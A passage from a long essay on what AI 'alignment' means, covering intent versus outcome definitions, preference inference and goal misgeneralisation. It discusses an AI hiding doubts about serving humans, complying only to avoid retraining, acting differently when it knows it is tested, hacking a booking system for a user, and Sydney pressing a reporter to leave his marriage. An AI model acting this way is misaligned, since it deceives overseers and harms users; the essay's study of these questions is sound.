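Kosoy prefers the older way of dividing the problem, which Rohin Shah had wanted to replace. Researchers first define what it means for an AI to be safe, then work out how to build one that fits the definition. A definition about behaviour has the advantage that it can be mathematical, so researchers could in principle prove that a design meets it, and nobody has to decide what the machine is "really" trying to do. The drawback, as Shah had warned, is that even a small error in the definition can be disastrous.

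How much this matters depends partly on how likely such failures are. The same defender saw no argument that an AI misled by a belief about simulations was a more likely danger than one that pursues the wrong thing. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is serious and would take a long time to solve. That seems right, and it is a reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem should be called "alignment".

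Evan Hubinger keeps both halves and tries to say how they fit together. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, calls an agent "impact aligned" if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. This is the broad sense, and he treats it as the real target. He then gives a formula:

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

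An agent's behavioural objective is, roughly, the goal an ideal observer would infer from watching everything it does. An agent is impact aligned if it does nothing terrible, and intent aligned if it would be impact aligned when pursuing its behavioural objective perfectly. It is capability robust if it pursues that objective well even in circumstances unlike its training. The doctors who recommended front sleeping were intent aligned but not capability robust. An agent with both properties is impact aligned, but an agent lacking one or both might still avoid doing harm for some other reason.

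Hubinger's "intent alignment" differs slightly from Christiano's. The machine that can only buy apples would pass Hubinger's test, since flawless apple-buying harms nobody, but it isn't trying to do what anyone wants. Hubinger defines good intentions by the results they would have in an agent that made no errors, so his account of intent also depends on a judgement about outcomes.

The formula's weak point is the word "well". A reviewer of *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous, unaligned AI. The formula implies that she lacks capability robustness, but the reviewer couldn't see in what sense she did. She could be the most capable researcher alive. The formula is true by definition if "performing well" just means not causing a catastrophe, but it is false if "well" has its ordinary meaning. An agent with a 1 in 10,000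 chance of making a catastrophic error in each weighty decision is performing very well in the ordinary sense, yet it has a 63% chance of making at least one such error over 10,000 decisions.

### A well-meaning person with vast power

The best argument for the broad sense of alignment starts with a question about people. In 2018 Alex Zhu asked how many people alive could safely become a quadrillion times more capable than they are. He guessed, without much confidence, that fewer than 100 would have a better-than-even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe, and he wouldn't have been surprised if the number were zero.

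Zhu was concerned about people in general, not mainly villains, because he thought most people lack what he called metaphilosophical competence, meaning some mixture of rationality, skill at philosophy, and the ability to tell whether one's philosophy is going well. Without it, a person who gained this much power might fall into an "epistemic pit", a mistaken conclusion that would take an enormous amount of time to escape, if it could be escaped at all. A religious leader, for instance, might sincerely want people to believe what is true, but Zhu thought that if such a leader gained this much power, the whole world would more likely than not stay religious forever.

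Using Christiano's distinction, one could reply that the leader has good values and bad judgement. Zhu denied that values and judgement can be separated so easily. He described a man who is selfish because he thinks everyone else is. People treat him coldly in return, which confirms his view. If he understood this, he might try being generous, find that others responded in kind, and stop being selfish. His selfishness looks like a value, but it rests on a mistake about the world, and he might not discover the mistake even if he were more intelligent, if he takes his values as fixed.

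If Zhu is right, an AI with intentions as good as a decent person's could still wreck the future, and making it more capable in the usual ways wouldn't prevent this. A definition that counts such an AI as aligned would then leave out one of the hardest parts of the alignment problem.

One critic objected that Zhu's numbers were too low. The critic thought that more than 1% of people, given such power, would let the world go on debating and changing its mind as it does now, and that many of them would first take easy wins such as preventing nuclear war. In a world of about 7.6 billion people, 1% is 76 million, which is 760,000 times Zhu's upper figure of 100. If the present world is tolerably safe from epistemic pits, empowering someone who leaves its deliberation alone should be too. Zhu granted that empowering the hundredth-best person would probably be better than the status quo, though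 he was gloomy about the status quo as well. Someone else suggested that much would depend on details, such as whether the person first heard a five-minute lecture on the danger of locking in their current values. Zhu doubted that this would help, because five-minute lectures had done little to stop people from building superintelligence.

Pits are also hard to recognise. Someone who travelled back in time to argue against a firmly held error would sound wrong to the people who held it. Zhu answered that this is why we need better principles for telling a pit from a correct conclusion. That's a fair answer, but his estimate still rests on little more than his impression of how people think.

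The thought experiment also gives one person total power. People are protected from each other's philosophical mistakes mostly because nobody has that much power, so the experiment may illustrate the danger of concentrating power more than it clarifies what "aligned" should mean.

### When philosophical competence and alignment conflict

One natural response to Zhu is to build an AI that is both aligned with people and very good at philosophy. This had been one of Dai's main hopes, but in December 2025 he argued that the two goals may conflict.

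Dai argues that philosophers haven't settled what values are or whether there is an objective morality, so anyone who reasons well about these questions today should be unsure of the answers. An AI that is unsure can't be certain that it ought to serve human values or intentions. If there is an objective morality, it may forbid something that people want, and perhaps the AI should obey the morality. Or an AI's real values may be whatever it would hold after long reflection, and these needn't match anyone else's. Dai thinks a competent person in this position should avoid moral catastrophes, gather resources that would be useful whatever turns out to be right, and wait for more philosophical progress. He sees no reason why a competent AI would conclude anything different about itself.

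Training an AI to be aligned could then make it a worse philosopher. The AI might adopt the view that there are no objective moral truths because that view fits best with serving people. It might profess uncertainty about values in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own. Or it might conclude that it should be less sure about serving humans, and learn to hide this conclusion. Dai sees a similar conflict in asking an AI to accept correction from people who understand the question less well than it does.

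This matters for the dispute about definitions because, on the motive-based view, developers can add competence separately. If Dai is right, gaining one of the most important kinds of competence changes an AI's motive, so a definition based only on motive describes something that may not last as the AI becomes wiser.

Dai said he was still unsure what to conclude, and his argument can be disputed on several points. It assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does, but one reply was that developers might build one system that does philosophy without applying the results to itself, another that plans on behalf of people and institutions, and a third that simply follows instructions. Another commenter saw no reason why being unsure what values *are* should make anyone unsure which ones to hold. People who have never settled the foundations of ethics still keep their promises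 to friends.

The argument also sets a high standard, since the conflict Dai describes is with being *completely* aligned. A small doubt rules out certainty, but it needn't change what the AI does on most days. One commenter said he would count it as a huge win if the first highly capable AI declined a request because it was unsure the request was right, as long as it didn't then ruin everything. Such an AI would not be fully intent aligned but might still produce a very good outcome, which somewhat supports judging alignment by outcomes.

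Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, agrees that philosophy matters to alignment but thinks people often exaggerate how much. He sees philosophy largely as a way of extending concepts to cases they weren't made for. For example, everyone agrees that a flat lie is dishonest, but philosophers argue about stranger cases. An AI will face many strange cases, so it matters how it extends the concepts it has learned.

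There may be no objectively correct way to extend concepts to new cases, so Carlsmith wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, extending concepts in ways that people would endorse. He distinguishes being able to do this from being disposed to do it. Like most people in the field, he expects very capable AIs to acquire the ability sooner or later. A superintelligent AI could work out how people would extend their idea of honesty to a new case, but it might not care. He therefore worries mainly about disposition, which puts him closer to Christiano than to Zhu.

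Carlsmith also thinks the standard Zhu has in mind is wrong for AI. It would suit a machine that was going to rule the universe, and he doesn't think anyone should build that. An AI that follows instructions doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that people would object to its killing everyone or copying itself out of its developers' control. People make philosophical mistakes all the time, and most are survivable. He writes that solving the alignment problem shouldn't mean guaranteeing the whole future in advance.

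Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation, where he wants something close to what the broad view requires, and wants it early. Advanced AIs will be able to manipulate the people who work with them, including those using them to make later AIs safer. Whether persuasion counts as manipulation is often a subtle question, and an AI may face versions of it that no human can follow. People can't put the question off until they have wiser AIs to help, because those AIs might already be manipulating them.

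### Actual, expected and typical results

Judging an AI's alignment by its results can mean at least three things. One is that alignment depends on actual results. Suppose two identical AIs run power grids that look identical, and each reroutes power through a line that looks sound. One of the lines has a hidden flaw that no inspection would have found, and it burns out. On this version of the view, one AI is aligned and the other isn't, even though both did the same thing. This version is the most open to the objection that it blames an AI for bad luck, and Großmann's example of the AI that invents the Transformer in 2000 counts against it for the same reason.

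Judging by expected results removes that kind of luck, but the verdict then depends on whose evidence is used. Suppose that rerouting saves 1 unit of cost, and that a burnout would cause a blackout that loses 100. The AI's own records put the chance of a burnout at 0.1%, so rerouting is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An engineer who has seen a worrying maintenance report that the AI never received puts the chance at 20%, so for her rerouting is worth 1 − 20 = −19. If she judges by her own evidence, she will call the AI misaligned because it lacked that report. If she judges by the AI's evidence, she is asking whether it acted sensibly given what it knew. The more an evaluator knows about what happened, the closer judging by her own evidence gets to judging by actual results.

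A third way is to ask how the AI would do across many situations, including ones it hasn't met. Hubinger's capability robustness is a standard of this sort. The two grid AIs are judged the same because they would do the same things in every situation, and a single hidden flaw has little effect on the overall result across thousands of ordinary days. The Boeing 737 MAX software does badly by this standard, and its failures can't be put down to bad luck, since any fair sample of flights includes some with a faulty sensor.

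The differences are easiest to see by comparing three machines. The first means well and is careful, but has had one unlucky accident. The second also means well, but takes reckless risks that have so far turned out well. The third is hostile, but is guarded so closely that it has never had a chance to hurt anyone.

| Judged by | Careful but unlucky | Reckless but lucky | Hostile but guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
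| Actual results | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Expected results, on the evaluator's evidence | Aligned | Misaligned | Depends on what the evaluator knows about the machine and its guards |
| Results across many situations | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned, if the situations include ones in which the guards fail |

Judging alignment by actual results gets all three wrong, at least for anyone deciding which machine to leave running. It also comes too late, because a dangerous machine counts as aligned until it does damage.

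The other two versions do better, but they have a different problem. They make being misaligned nearly the same as being dangerous, meaning likely to do serious harm in the situations a machine may meet. Reckless and hostile machines then get the same label, though a reckless one might need to reason better about probabilities and a hostile one should probably be switched off. Misalignment also can't explain why a machine is dangerous, since calling it misaligned would only repeat the claim. Almost every powerful machine would fail a stricter test that requires an AI to do no serious harm in *any* possible situation. Any surgeon would fail it too, because there is always some possible situation in which a reasonable decision kills the patient.

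Whether an agent counts as aligned in this sense therefore depends heavily on which situations are considered, as the guarded machine shows. One critic of the broad sense complained that it would let people call an AI aligned while it "desperately" craved murdering everyone, so long as it couldn't get away with it. The reply was that political alliances are often like that, and that people do call two governments aligned when neither cares much about the other. That is true, but such alliances can end when circumstances change. Anyone who calls the guarded machine aligned is considering only the situations in which the guards hold.

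## Two views that question whether the gap is real

People who define alignment by motive and people who define it by outcome agree that an agent values something and that its actions can fall short of it. Two other views question this. Economists often infer what people value from what they do, and on a strict version of this approach, someone who keeps acting against her stated aims has other aims. A newer doubt, from AI research, is that any behaviour fits many combinations of values and flaws, so even a complete record of what an agent does may not show whether it meant well.

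Both views challenge the common description of a dieter who says she values her health but eats cake on three evenings out of four. Most people would say she has a good aim and weak follow-through.

### Judging values by actions

Economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences". One argument for relying on them is that people have to give something up to make a choice, but not to say what they want. Another is that the method works. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study in which researchers inferred what Danish car buyers wanted from their choices under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce pollution. Google Maps used a similar method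 on 110 million trips to learn which routes people prefer, and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16% to 24%.

These methods assume that people do what they expect to be best, so the revealed preference view allows for losses that come from false beliefs. It doesn't imply that parents who laid babies on their fronts wanted them to die. The view mainly denies that people mistake their own values or fail to act on them.

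In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan applies this reasoning to mental illness. He distinguishes constraints, which limit what a person can do, from preferences, which determine what she chooses within those limits. Paralysis is a constraint, but he argues that alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, including a career and a stable family.

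Caplan proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to tell the two apart in unclear cases by considering whether incentives alone would change the behaviour. No threat will make a paralysed man walk, but if an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, Caplan concludes that he could have stopped all along and preferred not to. Much milder incentives often work too. Caplan cites studies in which the use of hard drugs was quite sensitive to price, and others in which many heavy users of alcohol and drugs gave them up for a moderate payment.

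A summary of the debate on Econlib applies Caplan's test to someone with an overeating disorder, who would put down a doughnut at gunpoint. The dieter would put down her cake too, so by this test she prefers eating it. Caplan would give her regret little weight, because expressing regret is an excellent way to avoid blame.

### Goals and urges

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks the test proves too much (*Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, 2020). Someone with a migraine lies in a dark room and moans, but would go somewhere bright and noisy at gunpoint, and nobody concludes from this that a migraine is a preference for dark rooms. Caplan had said in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness A Belated Reply* that physical illness changes both what people can do and what they want to do. For example, he can't lift as much weight when he is ill. Alexander replies that nobody who complains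 about having the flu is thinking about how much they can lift.

Alexander suggests separating goals, which are preferences a person endorses, from urges, which the person would rather not have. In his simplified model, the stronger one wins. Suppose a man's goal of staying sober for his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200. A drug lowers the urge to 180. Alcoholics Anonymous, a threat from his boss, a $20,000 deposit that he will lose if he drinks within a year, and learning better ways to think about future choices each add 20 to the goal, and therapy adds 10. The goal now wins by 190 to 180. Then a friend dies, which raises the urge to 200, and he stops attending meetings, which lowers the goal to 170, so he drinks again.

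A gun would add thousands to the side of sobriety. So the test shows that his urge has a limit, but not that he values drinking more than his family. His actions are also mixed evidence, since he drank but also put up $20,000 to stop himself. Alexander's first reply, *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, describes an alcoholic who attends meetings three times a week for three years, binges after one bad day and then attempts suicide. If he were only pretending to want sobriety, the pretence would be far out of proportion to the blame he might escape. Caplan allows that a "multiple selves" model might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, and it might fit the dieter too.

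The line between unwilling and unable is also blurry. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines a runner who normally stops after 5 km. He manages 6 and then 7 under threat of death, and 7.1 under a still worse threat, but nothing gets him to 7.2. The exhaustion that finally stops him is the same kind that made him want to stop at 5.

Alexander's distinction has its own difficulty, because people can endorse unwise goals. He mentions a person of normal weight who wants to be as thin as a supermodel. Her hunger is an urge she doesn't endorse, but it may serve her better than her goal does. If the dieter is like her, eating the cake may be less of a failure than she thinks.

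### One act, three explanations

Caplan would say the dieter ate the cake because of their values, and Alexander would say an urge overrode those values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone, however much we observe, cannot settle such a dispute.

They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They call this her policy, π. Two hidden things produce it. Her reward function, R, gives each act in each situation a score by her values. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all her skill, biases and weaknesses. So

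p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R. But many pairs of p and R give the same π. The table shows three pairs that fit the dieter's behavior.

| How she plans | Score for eating cake | Score for refusing | What she does | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well: she picks the higher score | 1 | 0 | Eats | 0 |
| Weakly: she adds 2 to the score of anything tempting in front of her | 0 | 1 | Eats | 1 |
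| Perversely: she picks the lower score | −1 | 0 | Eats | 1 |

A woman who eats cake may be planning well, weakly or perversely, and the act is the same in all three cases. A friend who wanted to help should bring her more cake in the first case and hide it in the other two.

Watching her in other situations doesn't help. Suppose she refuses the cake when someone threatens to shoot her for eating it. If she plans well, she loves cake but loves her life more. If she plans weakly, her fear of death outweighs the temptation. If she plans perversely, she hates being alive and chooses what she hates. Her promises and apologies are behaviour too, so the observer can explain them in the same three ways.

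Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that a helper that knows nothing about the planner can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss possible.

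### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

The perverse dieter seems absurd, and one might hope to exclude her by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that describes a planner and a reward function needs only a short addition to produce the person's policy, because it can run the planner on the reward function. So no pair that fits her behaviour is much simpler than the behaviour itself.
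2. A few extra lines turn her policy into a silly pair. One such pair gives a score of 1 to everything she does and 0 to everything else, and has her pick the highest score. Another gives −1 to everything she does and has her pick the lowest. In a third, she values nothing and would act this way regardless.
3. The silly pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

For example, suppose the best sensible account of the dieter takes 1,000 lines of code, and running it and relabelling the results takes 20 more. Then some silly account takes at most 1,020 lines, so the sensible one can't be much simpler. Another way to get a silly account with little extra code is to put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. This turns a woman who values health and plans weakly into one who hates health and makes the opposite mistakes.

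The argument assumes a programming language in which these tricks take little code, but someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages unreasonable, though they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

They also think the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones, but they don't prove this. They argue that a sensible account has to include the exact size of every bias. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change her mind when someone argues with her. The details that settle these disagreements have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. If this part of the argument fails, the pairs are still almost equally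 simple, so simplicity gives the observer little basis for choosing between them.

The result limits what an observer can learn, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to learn. Three suspects may fit all the evidence from a burglary even though only one of them did it.

### Limits that remain when people plan perfectly

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even when a person plans well, an observer can't fully recover her reward function from her behaviour, however much data he has. This is true even if he knows how she chooses, how she discounts the future and how the world responds to her.

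To see why, attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s. Raise the score of every act in s by Φ(s), and lower it by d × Φ(s′), where s′ is the situation that follows and d is the factor by which she discounts each later step. Over time the changes add up to

[Φ(s₀) − dΦ(s₁)] + d[Φ(s₁) − dΦ(s₂)] + … = Φ(s₀)

Only the number for her starting point remains. Every plan open to her gains the same amount, so she acts as before. This is harmless while circumstances stay the same. But if her acts start to have different consequences, two reward functions that used to lead to the same choices may lead to different ones.

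Beliefs cause a similar problem. A woman who eats a cake every evening may love sugar, or she may have misread the label and think the cake is sugar-free. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs, and what that means for predicting its actions in new conditions.

People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who samples many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. They first assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better it is than the others. Under stronger assumptions, the observer can also learn how much she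 likes each option. These are that her own estimates of what she likes become accurate, and that she chooses options more often the better she thinks they are.

### Assuming how people err

The usual way around these problems is to make an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they make random mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its standard form,

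(chance of eating cake) / (chance of refusing) = exp(b × [R(cake) − R(refusing)])

where b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The dieter eats cake three times as often as she refuses it. If b is 1, cake scores higher by the natural logarithm of 3, which is about 1.1. An observer who makes this assumption will conclude that she values cake more than refusing it, because it treats anything she does most of the time as what she wants.

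Suppose the observer instead assumes that she discounts delay by the earlier formula, A / (1 + kD), with k at 0.1 a day. Cake is worth 4 to her, and refusing it brings a health benefit worth 10 after 20 days. With the cake in front of her, she compares 4 with 10/3, or about 3.3, and eats. Thirty days ahead, she compares 4/4 = 1 with 10/6, or about 1.7, and resolves to refuse. On this account she values the health benefit two and a half times as much as the cake, although she eats the same amount of cake.

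Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed a method of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how it infers a person's preferences and biases, such as short-sighted planning, at the same time. Such a method can learn from details that the random-error model would treat as noise. For example, taking a longer route home to avoid the bakery makes much more sense if the dieter expects to give in than if the dieter simply loves cake.

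Researchers can also try to learn the errors instead of specifying them. Rohin Shah and colleagues explored this in work that Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try. One version starts with a planner that makes random errors and adjusts it to fit systematic ones. Another learns how people plan from tasks in which the observer already knows what they want. An observer might watch the dieter play games for money, learn what mistakes she makes, and use this to interpret her choice about the cake. But that works only if she makes the same kind of mistakes about cake as about money.

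Wrong assumptions can cause harm. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of an addict who would like to quit but, in the moment, approves of replies that feed the addiction and dislikes being told to stop. An AI that learns from these reactions will learn to feed the addiction. A user's ignorance can mislead an AI in the same way. In another example, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with his, and he approves because he sees only that he has a reservation.

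Dragan thinks AI systems should stay uncertain about what people want, because this keeps them from reading too much into a coincidence in their training data. She warns that uncertainty won't protect them from systematically biased feedback. An AI can only be unsure between explanations it can consider. If its model of people has no place for addiction, more data will make it more confident that the addict wants what he approves of. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that one standard method can find a reward function to explain any pattern of behaviour in which every act has some chance of occurring. If the method's assumption about how the agent chooses is wrong, it still produces an answer, which may not be the agent's real reward function.

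### Looking inside the mind

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only what people do. Evidence from inside the mind could rule out some of the silly pairs, because different processes can lead to the same act. If the dieter's brain compares the pleasure of the cake with its effect on her health before she gives in, she isn't someone who values nothing and eats automatically. Alexander makes a similar reply to Caplan, arguing that once we accept that people have internal states, pain explains why someone with a migraine stays in a dark room.

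Such evidence still needs interpretation. Alexander borrows his model of competing preferences from research on lampreys, a kind of fish. As he describes it, parts of the lamprey's brain propose different plans, each backed by an amount of dopamine, and another part carries out the plan with the most dopamine. If people work in roughly this way, a scientist might find one signal in the dieter's brain in favour of cake and another in favour of health, but measuring them wouldn't show which represents her values and which is an urge. Researchers can also look inside AI systems, as they did in the experiments with planted thoughts, but they would face the same question about any competing signals they found.

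### What it takes to have values at all

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. They infer that people make these judgments using shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Donald Davidson, whose account of weak will appeared earlier, gives a reason to think that some of them aren't optional.

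Davidson argued that we can't interpret someone's words and actions without assuming that she is mostly reasonable and mostly right about the world, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Suppose someone is said to hate cake, health and being alive, and to want to avoid all three, but her actions completely defeat these desires all her life. On Davidson's view, she doesn't really have those desires, because wanting something partly means tending to pursue it when one can. Saying that she "hates" these things would therefore misuse the word, and an observer could reject the claim without needing evidence against it.

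Davidson's principle of charity applies to the whole of a person's life, so it need not support Caplan. If we consider only the moment when a dieter eats cake, she seems most rational if she eats it because she wants it. But if she has also joined a gym, asked her husband to hide the biscuits and taken the long way home, an interpreter may make the best sense of her behavior by attributing one weakness to her. The principle gives no exact rule for how much weakness to allow.

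Daniel Dennett proposed a more practical standard. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its position, and predict what it will do. If this predicts its behaviour well, it has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. By this standard, the dieter values her health if assuming that she does helps us predict that she will order salad in advance and accept an offer to hide the cake.

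This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann. An observer who says "she wants whatever she does" can't predict anything until he knows what she will do. He can take predictions from the sensible account and relabel them, but then all his predictions depend on that account. An account that reverses every sign is harder to exclude in this way, because it predicts just as well without taking its predictions from the sensible one. Excluding it requires something like Davidson's point about what "want" means.

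Both philosophers accepted that more than one interpretation may fit a person equally well. Davidson compared such differences to those between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. But Dennett thought two interpretations might attribute quite different beliefs to someone, with no further fact that made one of them correct.

### Values that aren't settled

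Armstrong goes further in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, arguing that people often have no settled values for an observer to discover. In a 1950 survey, 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists could report freely from the USA, and 66% then said the same of American journalists in the USSR. When the order was reversed, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% supported the communist ones. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answers showed what these people really valued. Most of them probably had some sympathy for both press freedom and national loyalty, and the first question brought one of these to mind.

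Someone therefore has to decide how to fill in the missing parts, and Armstrong warns that this decision depends on values. For example, he asks whether people show their true values when drunk, and responds by asking whether they want that to be so, which they will probably decide when sober. He also worries that a powerful AI could make its own task easier by changing whatever circumstances shape people's values.

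The survey is weaker evidence about what people care about most. Armstrong himself presumes that people who reflect on their core values don't change them much. It is hard to imagine that parents' wish for their baby to live would depend on the order of the questions.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, raises a different problem by asking whether a person would count as aligned with herself. In *The self-unalignment problem*, he models a person as several parts that share a picture of the world but want different things, plus a process that combines those wants into actions. "What the person wants" could then mean at least three things: whatever the combining process produces, what the individual parts want, or an ideal compromise that couldn't be made better for one part without making it worse for another.

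Suppose one part of the dieter wants sweetness and another wants health, and she eats a stale cake at work because it happens to be on her desk.

| Option | Score for the part that wants sweetness | Score for the part that wants health |
|---|---|---|
| Stale cake at her desk | 5 | 1 |
| Small slice of good cake later | 6 | 4 |
| No cake | 0 | 10 |

If she wants whatever the combining process produces, she wanted the stale cake, and her gap is 0. If her parts are judged separately, she has a gap of 1 for the part that would have preferred the good slice and a gap of 9 for the part that would have preferred no cake. Eating the stale cake falls short of an ideal compromise, because the good slice is better for both parts. Whether the ideal compromise is the good slice or no cake depends on how much weight each part gets. With equal weights, the good slice and no cake are each worth 5 and the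 stale cake is worth 3, so her gap is 2.

Kulveit shows that an AI could do harm by adopting either of the first two meanings. If a user asks for help becoming more productive, an AI that serves only the request might make him stop caring about his friends and family. An AI that serves the parts might decide that a woman secretly wants to leave her partner, and book the couple a dreadful holiday to cause a break-up.

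Kulveit's real example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, so the chatbot seems badly misaligned with him. But he also wanted a shocking story, and he got one. Microsoft, too, may have wanted both publicity and a good reputation. Kulveit argues that if nobody says how an AI should treat people's inner conflicts, almost anything it does will count as aligned in some sense. He doesn't claim that Sydney was aligned.

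Asking which wants a person endorses, as Alexander does, may not be enough to resolve the conflict. Kulveit expects that people could settle into many different stable combinations of wants and endorsements. He also cites a theorem by Andrew Critch, which implies that an ideal compromise between parties with different beliefs must over time favour the party whose beliefs predict events best. A part of someone could therefore lose its influence just because it was worse at forecasting, which Kulveit finds somewhat cruel.

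Still, we can sometimes say that someone has failed even when their values are unsettled. Whatever weight each of the dieter's two parts gets, choosing the stale cake leaves her with a gap of between 1 and 9, because some other option always scores higher. But that conclusion depends on knowing how each part scores the options, and an observer would have to infer those scores from the same behaviour that left her values in doubt.

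## Can a mistake be told apart from a wrong aim?

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flights for its staff, and the assistant keeps booking flights that cost £40 more than the cheapest available. It may not know about the cheaper fares, or it may search carelessly. Or its training may have rewarded bookings with one airline, so that it now prefers that airline. The company loses £40 per booking in every case, but showing the assistant the cheaper fares will help only if it didn't know about them.

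People who define alignment by motive can't say whether this assistant is aligned until they know why it books the more expensive flights. Those who define it by outcome can call the assistant misaligned right away, but they still have to decide how to fix it and predict what it will do when it starts booking hotels. An economist who infers preferences from choices has to find out whether the assistant had seen the cheaper fare, because booking the more expensive one shows that it prefers the airline only if it had. People who doubt that agents have settled values need some way to check whether this assistant has them.

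Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that we can't tell a mistake from a wrong aim, however much behaviour we observe, without some assumption about how agents plan. The tests below rely on the assumption that an agent generally acts to get what it wants when it can see how.

### Five tests and how they mislead

| Test | Suggests a mistake | Suggests a wrong aim | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
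| Supply the missing information | The assistant switches to the cheaper flight | It sees the cheaper fare and books the dearer flight anyway | A badly motivated assistant may switch because it knows someone is checking. A well-meaning one may distrust the new information. |
| Give it more time | It finds the cheaper flight | It makes the same choice with a better excuse | A well-meaning agent may confuse itself by thinking for longer. |
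| Raise the stakes | It searches harder when £4,000 depends on it | It books the same airline whatever the cost | A large enough loss can outweigh a wrong aim too, as a gun outweighs an alcoholic's urge to drink. |
| Correct it | It applies the correction to later bookings | It complies once, or looks for a way round | It may comply only to avoid retraining, or mean well and forget. |
| See whether its errors scatter | The dear flights are spread over many airlines | They nearly all benefit one airline | A fixed false belief also produces consistent errors, and a clever agent may vary its behaviour on purpose. |

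The company learns more from a test when the two kinds of assistant would behave more differently. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would switch 90% of the time on seeing the cheaper fare, and one that favours the airline would switch 30% of the time. The company initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the assistant then switches, the probability that it made a mistake rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If it doesn't switch, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%.

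But an assistant that favours the airline and knows it is being tested may also switch 90% of the time. If it does, the probability of a mistake stays at 50%, and more tests that the assistant can recognise won't change that.

### A skilful agent that goes to the wrong place

In the best-known experiment on wrong aims in AI, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it earns more reward. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

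During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad results.

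Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path through the game: the agent was pursuing some goal, or it was following a routine that isn't directed at anything. They work out how probable the path is under each explanation, averaging over the possible goals or routines. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable if it was pursuing a goal than if it was following a routine.

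This separates skilful failure from clumsy failure, but not a wrong aim from a false belief. An agent that wanted the coin and was certain that coins are always at the right-hand end would take the same path. The agent often runs past a coin in plain view, which is a reason to doubt the false-belief explanation. But it may not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, a possibility Langosco and colleagues mention. For an agent this simple, there may be no real difference between wanting the coin while believing it is always at the end and just wanting to reach the end.

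Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments even to identify the agent's wrong aim, which could have been moving right or reaching the wall at the end of the level. The results favoured moving right. In a maze game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line, but nothing in the training showed whether they cared about the colour or the shape. When they then offered it a red line or a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow the colour and not the shape.

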